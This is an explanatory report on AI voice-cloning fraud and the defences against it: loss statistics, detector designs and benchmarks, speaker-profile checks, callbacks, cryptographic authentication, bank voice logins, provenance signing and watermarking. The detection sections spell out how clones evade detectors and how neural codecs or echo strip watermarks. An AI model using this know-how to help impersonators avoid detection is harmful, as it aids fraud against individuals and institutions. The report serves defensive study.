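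The rows overlap because each complaint has exactly one crime type, but complaints of any type can also be labeled "AI-related." A fake message from a minister would count as government impersonation, and would also appear in the AI-related row if it involved a suspected clone.

The label applies to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, whether it involves a cloned voice, a fake video, a generated photograph or a chatbot-written message. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. AI-related business email compromise, the category closest to the Fideuram case, accounts for only about 3%, or $30 million. PPC Land gives one figure specific to voice cloning. People lost just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related total, to distress calls, which use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in an emergency rather than a public figure.

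Complaints from children also suggest that the "AI-related" label is broad. People aged 17 or younger filed 355 AI-related complaints and lost about $126,000, or roughly $356 each. Extortion was the most common crime in this age group, so many of these complaints may well have been about images.

The total depends on what victims noticed, and the FBI warns that many do not realise how far AI may be involved. PPC Land concludes that the figure is almost certainly too low. Some complaints must wrongly blame AI, because people also mistake real voices for synthetic ones, as Müller and Choong's players often did. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out, but an undercount is more likely, because victims who never suspect a clone don't report one.

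Losses from government impersonation almost doubled from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, and complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424. The FBI lists its warning about cloned voices of senior officials under this heading, but it also treats government impersonation as one of the two main kinds of call-centre fraud, so the increase may not be due to voice cloning. Staff at one call centre that police raided in India had pretended to represent agencies such as the Social Security Administration. Such callers need to sound official, but they don't need to imitate a particular person's voice.

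Business email compromise would be a better place to look for an effect on companies, because it includes fraudulent payment requests in an executive's name. Reported losses were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. They rose only 3% over two years in which cloning became much better and cheaper, so they show no sign that cloned executives have caused a surge. Companies may have improved their payment checks at the same time, or email alone may already have worked well enough for the fraudsters.

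One large case could multiply a year's reported losses. Fideuram's transfers, about $108 million, were more than three times the American losses from AI-related business email compromise reported for all of 2025. They took place in Italy in 2026, so those figures would not include them. Because the totals contain so few large cases, they can jump from one year to the next even if the number of attempts stays the same.

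Reported losses can sometimes be recovered. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money. Fideuram recovered about 56% of its loss. In both cases, it was important to contact the receiving banks before the money moved on.

Larger estimates are also in circulation. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a calculation by the Consumer Federation of America, which tries to allow for crimes that nobody reported. It puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The method seems to be simple multiplication. The federation's overall estimate of $148.2 billion is 7.1 times the FBI's total of $20.9 billion, and

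7.1 × $893 million ≈ $6.3 billion

Its estimate for cryptocurrency crime is also 7.1 times the FBI's figure, so the $6.3 billion contains no separate evidence about AI. The $6.3 billion estimate is based on the assumption that AI-related fraud goes unreported at the same rate as every other online crime, and all the uncertainty of the original label remains.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recorded $7.9 billion in investment fraud for 2025, while the FBI recorded $8.6 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. These figures can't be added together because one victim can complain to both agencies. Neither agency publishes the number of people who lost money to the cloned voice of a particular public figure, which would matter most for public voice archives.

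### Where the reference audio came from

Il Post says that interviews, conference talks and company videos can supply enough speech to clone someone as publicly visible as Nastasi, but it doesn't claim that his impersonators used any of them. They could equally have recorded him on the phone.

In the Fideuram case, the supply of recordings apparently did not decide whose voice the fraudsters cloned. They imitated both Messina and Nastasi but, as far as anyone has reported, cloned only Nastasi's voice. Messina runs Italy's biggest bank and presumably has more speech online than Nastasi, who heads a law firm's Italian office. The fraudsters needed easy access to a voice, but they apparently chose the one that suited their story, since an outside lawyer was a natural person to call to confirm a confidential deal.

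An archive would have made little difference in the other private cases involving senior people. Anyone can find Crosetto or Rubio speaking on television. In Wiles's case, the hard part was getting the private phone numbers, which no podcast archive contains. With €95 million at stake, Nastasi's impersonators would have had good reason to spend a week looking for a clean recording.

Jones's impersonator probably had the simplest task. Jones hosted the hijacked podcast, so its episodes were already a collection of his speech, and no software was needed to find him. Podnews doesn't report whether the clone was made from those episodes. If it was, this would be the only one of these cases in which a podcast's back catalogue supplied the voice, though the source would still have been an ordinary feed rather than a speaker-labelled archive.

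Labels might help more with someone like Moser, whose recordings are probably harder to find, but archives built from podcasts may contain very few county police officers. An archive that also covered local news broadcasts and council meetings would be more useful to a gang that wanted to imitate those officers.

The lack of cases traced to an archive is only weak evidence that impersonators don't use archives. A cloned voice carries no record of the clip used to make it, and the police mainly need to find the money and the people who took it. Someone could also use an archive just to find a good passage, then copy the audio from the podcast's own feed. Their computer would then contain an ordinary podcast episode, and only their search history would show how they found it.

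## How well software detects synthetic speech

Some impersonations leave a recording, such as the voicemail in Steve Moser's voice, that an analyst can run through a detector. Software is usually better than people at detecting synthetic speech. The detector that Müller and Choong tested alongside their players was more than 84% accurate on every family of speech generator, and more than 99% on four of the ten. But detectors have often done well on familiar kinds of recording and badly on new ones, and an impersonator may use a cloning system that the detector was not trained on.

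### From a recording to a score

All current detectors have the same two parts, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026). The first converts the sound into a set of numbers called features, and the second, a classifier, turns the features into a score. Engineers designed the features of older detectors by hand, for example to measure how a sound's energy varies with frequency. Many newer detectors take their features from a large model that learned the patterns of speech from real recordings.

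*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of the newer kind. It divides the recording into short frames and describes each one with 1,024 numbers. It then combines the frames into a single summary, giving some more weight than others. The summary is the same size whatever the length of the clip. A classifier turns it into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the speech is more likely to be synthetic.

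The detector learns from clips that people have already labelled as real or synthetic. Each clip produces a penalty that depends on the detector's score p:

penalty = −ln(p) for a synthetic clip, or −ln(1 − p) for a real one

A synthetic clip with a score of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 receives a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's 590 million internal values to reduce the average penalty. The formula does not specify what synthetic speech sounds like, so using any consistent difference between the real and synthetic training clips will reduce the penalty, even if the difference has nothing to do with cloning.

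### What a detector can learn by mistake

ASVspoof is a series of research competitions whose datasets are the field's standard tests. In the 2019 and 2021 datasets, the real clips tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones, so a detector could do well by measuring silence. King describes a team whose detector achieved a leading result on the 2019 test after the team trimmed the silences from its training data.

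Detectors may also learn to recognise the speakers. The training part of ASVspoof 2019 has only 20 speakers, and Dar and Ross argue in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) that detectors partly associate particular voices with the "real" or "synthetic" label. They devised a measure of how much a detector's score for a clip depends on the speaker's identity, then used voice conversion to change the speaker in 500 real clips. Scores changed 19 to 31 times as much for clips they had rated as sensitive as for clips they had rated as stable.

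The experiment shows that some detector scores change easily, but it doesn't establish that speaker identity is the reason. The measure mostly picks out clips whose scores are already near the threshold, where any change has a larger effect. Voice conversion also makes a clip synthetic, so a good detector should react to it.

One way to remove such shortcuts is to match the real and synthetic clips closely. *ArcticEcho* (Gangopadhyay, Singh and colleagues, 2025) pairs recordings of 18 people reading sentences aloud with clones of their voices reading the same sentences, made using three systems including ElevenLabs. Simple detectors were 93% to 99.9% accurate when trained and tested on an older dataset, FakeOrReal. The same detectors were only 53% to 66% accurate on ArcticEcho, where guessing would give 50%.

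But matching the clips did not make the detectors generalize better. Those trained on ArcticEcho were only 51% to 72% accurate on FakeOrReal, perhaps because they had learned the traces of just three cloning systems. King considers unfamiliar generation methods the hardest problem in detection, and notes that even poor-quality synthetic speech can get past a detector that was not trained on that method.

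### Phone lines, languages and emotions

Familiar cloning methods can also become hard to detect when the audio is compressed or sent over a telephone line. AASIST, a widely used detector from 2022, has an equal error rate of 0.83% on the ASVspoof 2019 test. Dar and Ross ran it without retraining on the 2021 test, which adds telephone lines and audio compression, and the rate rose to 17.39%. The rate for another detector, RawNet2, rose from 4.11% to 12.41%. The speakers also differed between the tests, so the telephone lines and compression may not explain the whole increase.

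Phone calls and compression discard fine detail that might have revealed a clone. Even if someone had recorded the calls to Molesini and Moratti, for example, an analyst would have had only the sound that came through the phone line. Calls and compression also leave traces in genuine speech. Some cloning systems build their output with neural audio compressors, and software can identify the traces these leave. But King points out that internet calls may use the same kind of compressor, so finding such traces doesn't prove that a voice is synthetic.

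Detection accuracy also varies between languages. In *Profiling the Voice* (2026), a study of public figures' voices, one detection model had an equal error rate of 13.97% in English and 21.13% in Chinese. The two datasets also used different speakers and cloning systems, so language is only one possible cause of the difference.

Changes in a speaker's emotion can also affect detection. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) tested seven detectors on four datasets, comparing speech in one emotion with speech whose emotion changes partway through. The change altered the detectors' error rates at a fixed threshold. A detector trained mostly on calm, read-aloud speech may therefore be less reliable on a podcast, where the economist might start laughing mid-answer.

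### Perturbed Public Voices

*Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)* (Gao, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the situation that concerns the economist because its dataset consists of public figures' voices. It contains 257,440 clips of 206 deceased politicians, journalists, actors and other well-known people. Of these clips, 10,240 are real and the rest are synthetic.

The researchers looked for interviews, speeches and podcasts on YouTube because an impersonator would probably do the same. They separated the voices with diarization software and checked by hand which one belonged to the public figure. Three language models then wrote scripts of about 100 words. Some scripts suited the person's public character and others deliberately did not, and some drew on news articles from the last five years of the person's life. Seven text-to-speech systems and three voice-conversion systems,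 dating from 2020 to 2025, produced the synthetic speech:

206 people × 10 methods × 120 clips = 247,200 synthetic clips

A second version of the dataset adds one of ten distortions, such as compression or echo, to each synthetic clip.

Gao and colleagues trained 22 detectors on In-the-Wild, the collection of real and fake celebrity clips from the internet, and averaged their predictions. They report a combined score out of 100, which fell from 99.89 on In-the-Wild to 56.42 on the undistorted version of the new dataset and 60.82 on the distorted one. The combined score is the average of three measures:

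- F1, which is high only if the detectors catch most of the fakes and most of their alarms are correct.
- AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50.
- 100 minus the equal error rate.

For the distorted version, this gives

(21.92 + 84.54 + 76.0) / 3 = 60.82

F1 is by far the lowest of the three because the detectors flagged only 12.3% of the fakes, though they passed 99.9% of the real clips. With a lower threshold, set at the equal error rate of 24%, they would have caught 76% of the fakes but also flagged 24% of the real clips. Part of the drop in performance therefore came from a threshold that suited the older recordings. An analyst with enough new examples could correct the threshold, but would still face a very high error rate.

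Newer cloning systems were generally harder to detect. On the distorted clips, the equal error rate was 13.1% for a system from 2020 and 32.2% for XTTS-v2, from 2024. But Zonos, from 2025, had a rate of only 14.4%.

The type of distortion made an even bigger difference, with the combined score ranging from 44.92 to 85.08. The most damaging distortion put the score about 16 points below the overall result, while compression and a telephone-like filter raised the score. This may be because Gao and colleagues, by their own description, distorted only the synthetic clips. A detector that reacted to the filter would have seemed to recognise clones, but it might also have flagged filtered real speech if the test had included any.

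Training on the new dataset worked better. Detectors trained on its undistorted version scored 88.96 on In-the-Wild, and those trained on the distorted version scored 84.42, a difference that could be due to chance. The 22 detectors are all variants of four fairly simple designs, and the dataset is entirely in English. The results are good evidence that a perfect score on one collection can fail to predict performance on another, but weak evidence of how well the best detectors of 2026 perform.

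### The current best

Speech-DF-Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks detectors on 14 test sets. Its main measure is a pooled equal error rate, which combines the scores from all 14 sets and applies a single threshold to them. This is demanding because a detector can't use one threshold for phone calls and another for studio recordings.

Lin and colleagues reported the lowest pooled rate on the leaderboard in July 2026, at 1.454%. A detector from the company Modulate had a nearly equal pooled rate of 1.586%, and its average rate was slightly lower than theirs when each test set had its own threshold (1.10% against 1.24%).

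Lin and colleagues also trained the old AASIST design on their own data, which helps separate the effect of the training from that of a larger model. The table gives equal error rates.

| Test set | AASIST, original training | AASIST, new training | *Teffic-Audio* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.83% | 16.23% | 0.24% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone lines | 11.46% | 20.64% | 2.04% |
| In-the-Wild | 43.01% | 2.23% | 1.32% |
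| ASVspoof 5 | 35.53% | 15.90% | 1.41% |
| ADD 2022, track 1 | 47.92% | 29.85% | 7.03% |
| All 14 sets, pooled | 32.77% | 15.67% | 1.45% |

(The leaderboard's figure for AASIST on the phone-line test is lower than the 17.39% that Dar and Ross measured, so details of the procedure evidently matter.)

Retraining alone halved AASIST's pooled error rate. Its error rate on In-the-Wild fell from near chance to 2.23%, but its result on ASVspoof 2019 was no longer excellent. With only 0.3 million parameters, AASIST was probably too small to learn such varied material well. The much larger model did well on both test sets.

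Lin and colleagues' training set contains about 4.6 million synthetic clips, half of them from a single dataset of cloned celebrity voices. Training on random samples of the merged data gave a pooled error rate of 7.2%. Giving each speech generator equal weight reduced it to 6.5%, and adding nearly two million more real clips reduced it to 5.4%. The largest improvement, to 1.45%, came from altering training clips to imitate echo, background noise, compression and bad connections. Many earlier detectors may therefore have failed on phone audio because of how they were trained.

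ASVspoof 5, from 2024, has more varied speakers than the earlier competitions and includes attempts to fool detectors. Lin and colleagues' detector had an error rate on it of 17.8% with a simpler set of alterations and 1.4% with the full set. Modulate's detector had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 0.38%. The freely available detectors there had rates between 12% and 45%, so a journalist who downloads one may get far higher error rates than the headline figures.

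Some of the progress comes from training on data similar to the test data. Lin and colleagues trained on the official training portions of several of the 14 collections, including ASVspoof 5, although the test portions mostly use other cloning systems. They did not train on In-the-Wild, so the 1.32% result better indicates how the detector handles unfamiliar recordings. But In-the-Wild dates from 2022, and its fakes were made with much older systems than an impersonator could use now.

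Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a harder test because it uses clips that circulated on social media or that people submitted to detection services as suspicious. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that audio detectors' AUC was about 50% lower on this benchmark than on earlier ones. A drop that large would bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

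Those results are for detectors from 2024. The leaderboard's 14 test sets include neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor Perturbed Public Voices, so its figures don't show whether today's best detectors have solved the problem these two collections exposed.

### Comparing a clip with the person's real speech

General detectors don't need the speaker's identity. If a clip is supposed to be of the economist, however, an analyst can also compare it with recordings known to be hers. An archive could supply these recordings and so help expose impersonators.

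*Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary voiceprints could detect synthetic speech. The method compares the suspicious clip's voiceprint with the voiceprint of each reference clip of the person supposedly speaking, then takes the highest similarity score. If three reference clips scored 0.42, 0.55 and 0.70, the result would be 0.70. The method labels the suspicious clip fake if the result is below a threshold. A second version compares the clip's voiceprint with the average of all the reference voiceprints.

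The comparison method never trains on synthetic speech, so it can't become too dependent on the traces of particular generators. On In-the-Wild, its best version had an equal error rate of 15%, while three conventional detectors had rates of 33%, 51% and 53%. On ASVspoof 2019, which the conventional detectors were trained for, the best of them had a rate of 1% and the comparison method had 7%. Background noise made the comparison method much less accurate, though including noise in its training reduced the effect.

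Accuracy improved with more reference clips. When the system compared each test clip with an average voiceprint, the improvement levelled off at about 20 reference clips, or 80 seconds of speech, since the system used four seconds of each. When it used the highest similarity to any single reference clip, accuracy kept rising as clips were added. This is the best evidence that a defender can benefit from a large collection. However, some of the gain may have come from reference clips taken from the same recording as the test clip, which would make a real clip unusually easy to recognise.

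Later methods compare individual speech sounds. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses 100 reference clips to build a profile of how a person pronounces each vowel and consonant. The software compares every sound in a suspicious clip with its closest match in the profile and averages the differences. In one sentence spoken by a clone of Donald Trump's voice, two vowels differed most from his real speech. An expert could point to these differences in court, which is harder to do with a single unexplained score.

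On the In-the-Wild dataset, the sound-by-sound method had an equal error rate of 27.5%, against 30.9% for a method that compared whole clips using the same speech model. On a dataset that includes ElevenLabs clones, the rates were 17.6% and 26.5%. The sound-by-sound method did much worse than the whole-clip method on ASVspoof 2019 (25.8% against 6.8%), where many clips contained less than a second of usable speech. Moderate noise raised the whole-clip method's error rate by an average of about 8 percentage points but barely affected the sound-by-sound method.

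*Profiling the Voice* most clearly measures how much genuine recordings of a speaker help detection. The researchers tested five detection models with and without a profile of the speaker's pronunciation and overall voice. They used the Famous Figures recordings for English and compiled a new set of recordings of ten Chinese public figures.

| Average equal error rate of five models | Without the profile | With the profile |
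|---|---|---|
| English | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Chinese | 28.3% | 16.2% |

The profile roughly halved the errors in English. The paper also reports error rates between 40% and 69% for several well-known general detectors on the same English recordings. However, most of these detectors were old or had been trained on old data, and they did not include the best detectors of 2026.

Each profile used only 1% of the person's genuine speech in the collection. The Famous Figures dataset has about 2,650 real clips per person, with an average length of eight seconds, so this comes to

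0.01 × 2,650 × 8 seconds ≈ 212 seconds

or about three and a half minutes. One interview with the economist would provide that much, and she could also record it herself. As with cloning, most of the benefit seems to be available without a large archive. An archive would still be valuable to a journalist who can't reach her, and for choosing reference clips with a similar microphone, mood or date.

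The reference recordings must also be genuine. If an archive contained cloned episodes like those in Sanderson Jones's feed, an analyst who relied on the highest similarity score might match a new clone to an old one and declare the new one real.

### Where a good clone gets through

Comparing voiceprints detects a fake only if the clone's voiceprint differs from the real person's. The *MiniMax-Speech* results showed that good clones can now score as high as genuine recordings, so the 15% error rate from 2022 would probably be higher today. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) used clones of Mandarin speakers to test commercial speaker-verification systems and found that the systems provided only a partial defence.

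The software can also mistakenly reject a real person who sounds unusual. A recording of the economist speaking with a cold on a poor phone line could be less similar to her interviews than a clean clone would be. Raising the similarity threshold enough to catch the clone would then also reject the real call.

Profiles of individual sounds may catch clones that match the overall voice, but *Profiling the Voice* added them to models already trained on synthetic speech, so clones from an unfamiliar system could still be harder to detect. General detectors are also much better than they were. On In-the-Wild, Lin and colleagues' system has an error rate of 1.32% without any information about the speaker, compared with 15% for the best method that Pianese and colleagues tested. None of these studies added a person's genuine recordings to a detector that accurate, so the benefit to the best current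 systems could be much smaller than the halving in the table.

### Putting a name to a synthetic voice

Voiceprints can also help a platform identify whom a clip imitates. In August 2026, the company Hive launched a service that compares audio with an index of more than 500 politicians, actors, athletes and other public figures. Hive's *Introducing Celebrity Voice Detection Model* (2026) says the service returns the names of any matches with confidence scores, but gives no accuracy figures. A real speech by a politician should also match, so a match doesn't mean the voice is fake. Hive therefore suggests combining the service with its separate detector of AI-generated audio.

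The index serves the same purpose as the voiceprints in a speaker-labelled archive and has the same gaps. It would help protect a film star, but the 500 people it covers might not include an economist and almost certainly don't include a county sheriff's officer.

A related task is to identify whose recordings were used to make a synthetic voice. The Japanese company Parakeet offers a free demonstration of Paramatch, which names the three speakers in its database who sound most similar to the synthetic voice. According to Parakeet Inc.'s *Whose Voice is that Synthesized Audio?* (2026), the results are for reference only and can't serve as the basis for a legal judgment.

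Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tried to match voice clones with the right person in a database of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With a general voiceprint model and a threshold based on real speech, the system missed 32% of one cloning program's imitations of actors in the database. At the same threshold, about half of the clones of people outside the database matched an unrelated actor in it. Lowering the threshold would identify more of the true sources but also produce more false matches.

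A model trained on voice actors reduced false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Voice actors are especially hard to tell apart because many have similar trained voices and each performs in many styles. An archive of economists and executives should produce fewer mistakes, but Kato's basic problem would remain. A clone that sounds like the victim to a listener may still score below the threshold for a voiceprint match. Pianese and colleagues' method would correctly call that clip a fake, because it tests a claim that the speaker is the economist. A tracing tool starts without a claimed name, so the same low score means it fails to identify her.

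### When most clips are real

A detector's error rates don't show how often its alarms are right. That also depends on how common fakes are among the clips it checks. Suppose that a platform checks 100,000 clips and one in 1,000 is fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips:

- Of the 100 fakes, it flags 90.
- Of the 99,900 real clips, it flags 4,995.

The share of alarms that are right is

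90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98 of every 100 clips the detector flags are genuine speech, so removing every flagged clip would be a mistake. The detector is still useful, because a flagged clip is about 18 times as likely to be fake as a clip chosen at random.

| Clips being checked | Share that are fake | Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
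| All uploads | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| All uploads, with the best 2026 error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 98.5% | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Clips of a public figure from unofficial channels | 1 in 10 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| Recordings that somebody already suspects | 1 in 2 | 90% | 5% | 95% |

These figures are invented, except for the best 2026 error rate. Choosing which clips to check can evidently matter more than having a better detector. A service like Hive's might be most useful for this, since it could pick out clips containing a public figure's voice before a detector checks them for synthesis.

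A platform could also choose a stricter threshold. If the detector then wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real clips and still caught 60% of the fakes, about 38% of the clips flagged across all uploads would be fake, but the detector would miss 40 of the 100 fakes. A score of 0.9 does not mean that a randomly chosen upload has a 90% chance of being fake, because Lin and colleagues trained the detector on equal numbers of real and synthetic clips.

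False alarms would also be a problem for an archive that wanted to keep cloned speech out of its profiles. Radar adds about 20,000 podcast episodes a day. If nearly all were genuine and a detector wrongly flagged 1.454% of the genuine ones, someone would have to investigate about 290 false alarms every day.

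## Checks and safeguards that do not depend on recognising a fake

Someone who has just answered the phone usually has no recording to run through a detector, and they cannot reliably tell by ear whether a voice is fake. But they can check whether the economist really made the call without judging how the voice sounds.

### Calling back and asking a colleague

The simplest check is to hang up and call the person back on a number saved before the call. An impersonator may be able to make a call appear to come from that person's number, but usually can't answer their phone. The FBI advises people to find the number independently, because one supplied in a suspicious message may lead back to the impersonator. If a contact writes from a new number or app, it advises confirming the change through the old one.

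A callback can prevent a loss only if it comes before the payment. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call from someone who sounded like an acquaintance, Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in hospital and needed money. The man sent 95,990 rupees within an hour and only then contacted the real Ajoy, who had not called him.

Who places the call also matters. The lawyer's call that seemed to confirm the Fideuram deal came from the fraudsters. If the bank's chairman, Paolo Molesini, had rung Carlo Messina on a number he already had, he would probably have learned that Messina had asked for nothing.

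A bank that rings a customer to check a payment may not get through. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) cites surveys in which about 85% of consumers no longer answer unknown numbers. British customers can call many of the large banks themselves by dialling 159, according to The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank*, so they don't have to trust a number that the caller gave them. However, 159 can't help them check a call from someone claiming to be the economist.

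Approval by a second person works later in the fraud, when the victim already believes the caller and is about to pay. It helps only if the second person checks separately. Suppose that a scheme fools 30% of the people who look into it. Two independent checkers would both be fooled in

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of cases, but if the second takes the first one's word, the figure stays at 30%. Reuters mentions no separate check with Messina before Fideuram's finance department arranged the transfers. Several people may have handled the payment without anyone but Molesini judging whether the request was real.

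### Code words and personal questions

A code word agreed in advance stops an impersonator who can copy a voice but does not know the word. The FBI recommends one for families, and Lisa Grahame, Starling Bank's security chief, told customers that agreeing on one takes only a few minutes. The person receiving the call should ask for the word and never say it first.

If an impostor hears a code word during a call, it can't safely be used again. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government systems, describe the same weakness in passwords, which can be replayed because they are identical every time. People also forget code words, and a journalist who has never met the economist won't have agreed one with her.

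Asking a caller a personal question is a check that needs no preparation. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how a Ferrari executive used one to stop an impersonator in 2024. The answer has to be private, though. Over forty interviews, the economist may well have mentioned her old school and her dog's name, and a searchable transcript makes these details quick to find. An archive can therefore add to the risk even if a ten-second clip is enough to clone her voice.

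### Channels that prove who is at the other end

Suppose the economist's employer accepts payment requests only through an app, and her phone holds a secret key. When she makes a request, the employer's server sends a new random number, her phone signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. An impersonator could not get through with a clone of her voice, because the exchange does not use sound, or with a copy of an earlier exchange, because the number is different each time.

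Codes that people type in or read aloud are weaker, because an impostor who persuades the economist to read out a login code can pass it straight to the real service. The stronger methods NIST describes prevent this by tying the signature to one connection or website, so it fails anywhere else. The impersonators in the FBI's warning asked for login codes, and the FBI advises people never to send one to anyone.

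Encryption alone doesn't verify anyone's identity. The same impersonators moved their targets to Signal or WhatsApp, which keep outsiders from reading a conversation but don't prove that the person who opened the account is a cabinet minister. Similarly, Goldstein and Sattar point out that a verified company name on the phone's screen doesn't protect against a cloned voice once the call is connected.

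Secure logins at Fideuram would not have been enough by themselves, because the chairman really did order the payment and would have passed any identity check. The message from Messina needed authenticating instead.

### Voice as a bank login

Some banks treat a caller's voice as proof of identity. Lloyds, one of Britain's largest banks, still offered this in November 2026. According to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*, callers enter their details and say "My voice is my password", and software compares the recording with a stored voiceprint. The bank tells customers that only they will be able to reach their account information this way.

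In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds account with a clone made from five minutes of his speech, and could see his balances and recent transactions (summarised in Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*). Lloyds may have improved the system since then, but it doesn't mention any defence against clones in its description of the system. For the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a reporter did much the same with their own account, using a clone made from a radio interview. A stranger would also have to know the customer's details.

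The fixed phrase used to offer some protection, since a thief needed a recording of the customer saying it. But a cloning system can produce the phrase from a recording of different words, such as a podcast. EPFL's *What your voice gives away* (2026) also points out that customers can't change their voice as easily as a stolen password.

The accuracy figures for voice login systems can be misleading. NIST requires biometric logins in general to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but that figure covers only impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. A voice system could meet the standard and still accept most cloned voices. For voice, NIST states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used", but this rule covers government systems, and private banks don't have to follow it.

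The industry has not reached the same conclusion. Amazon ended its voice login for call centres on May 20, 2026, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blamed weak investment, though the move looks like a response to cloning. Microsoft was due to release its own voice login less than four months later, and its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) advertises the feature as a way to reduce fraud. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, a small American lender, announced a voice login for early 2026 in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*.

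Bank supervisors and complaints bodies seem mostly to leave the choice to the banks. In a dispute about Halifax, which also uses voice recognition, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service said the design of security systems was primarily a matter for the bank's commercial judgement. The European Central Bank gave eurozone banks until October 31, 2026 to produce a plan for AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Yubico's *What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means*. Yubico, which sells security keys, recommends that banks start with identity checks, including those at call centres, but mentions no ban on voice logins.

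Replacing voice login with personal questions doesn't help. An expert in KQED's *Why does my bank want my voice to login* explains that banks turned to voices partly because so much personal data had already leaked. The Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) describes identifying questions by phone as "no longer enough", and links about 40% of direct-deposit fraud to calls asking to change a bank account. Lloyds falls back on security questions when its voice check fails, so an impersonator who knows the answers may still get into a customer's account.

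An app with a stored key is safer, but some customers can't use one. When a New Zealand customer complained that a bank's move to this kind of authentication was unfair to older people, the ombudsman sided with the bank because it still offered help by phone and at branches (Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025)). Phone and branch services then need good checks too.

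### Signed recordings

Publishers can help people find out where a recording came from by attaching a signed provenance record, a tamper-evident note of who published the file and what was done to it. The best-known standard for these records is C2PA, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

To sign a sound file, the publisher's software first reduces it to a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that this exact file was signed with the publisher's key. The signature doesn't prove that the voice in the file is real. Whoever took over Sanderson Jones's podcast account might have been able to sign the fake episodes too, if the account controlled the key.

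A 20-second clip cut from a signed episode no longer matches the hash. Editing software that supports the standard can add a signed entry describing the cut, but other software, or a site that converts uploads to its own format, may drop the record. Playing the episode through a loudspeaker and recording it again produces a new file with no record.

### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound, too faint to hear, that software can detect. It needs no separate record, so it can survive a change of file format. Some watermarks only mark a clip as synthetic, while others carry a message, such as an ID number for the system that made it. Whoever generates the speech has to add the watermark. Laws increasingly require this, but people who run a freely available cloning model on their own computers can leave it out.

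Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained the software that adds the mark together with the software that looks for it. The detector's target score is 1 for unmarked speech and 0 for marked speech, and the penalty for each pair of clips is

(1 − score of the unmarked clip)² + (score of the marked clip)²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both clips go through simulated damage before they reach the detector, so the system can keep the penalty low only by making marks that survive the damage.

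The test used 1,000 clips and compared the new design with two established watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark. The table shows the share of marked clips each system recognised when it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. Random guessing would recognise about 1%.

| Treatment of the clip | AudioSeal | WavMark | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Ordinary compression, six settings | 100% | 83–100% | 80–97% |
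| Loss of high frequencies, roughly as on an old phone line | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Simulated room echo | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Four recent neural codecs | 1–2% | 0–2% | 63–84% |

A neural codec is a compressor trained on recordings to rebuild sound from very little data. The established watermarks held up well against everything except neural codecs. The new design did better, partly because it was trained on two of the four codecs. It recognised far fewer clips after repeated re-encoding, and its weak result with echo suggests it might not survive re-recording in a room.

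*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) explains why these codecs are a problem. A watermark hides in details that listeners can't hear, and a neural codec discards such details to save space. This can happen without an attack, because ordinary storage and transmission can involve the same kind of processing (Chernin and Fetaya, *CRAW*, 2026).

Several papers, including *NeuMark* (2026) and *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), therefore move the mark into the information that codecs keep. The second paper also examines how audible the mark is, since a mark that is harder to lose can be easier to hear. In Juvela's test, 26 listeners heard little difference between marked and unmarked speech, so the mark need not be very noticeable.

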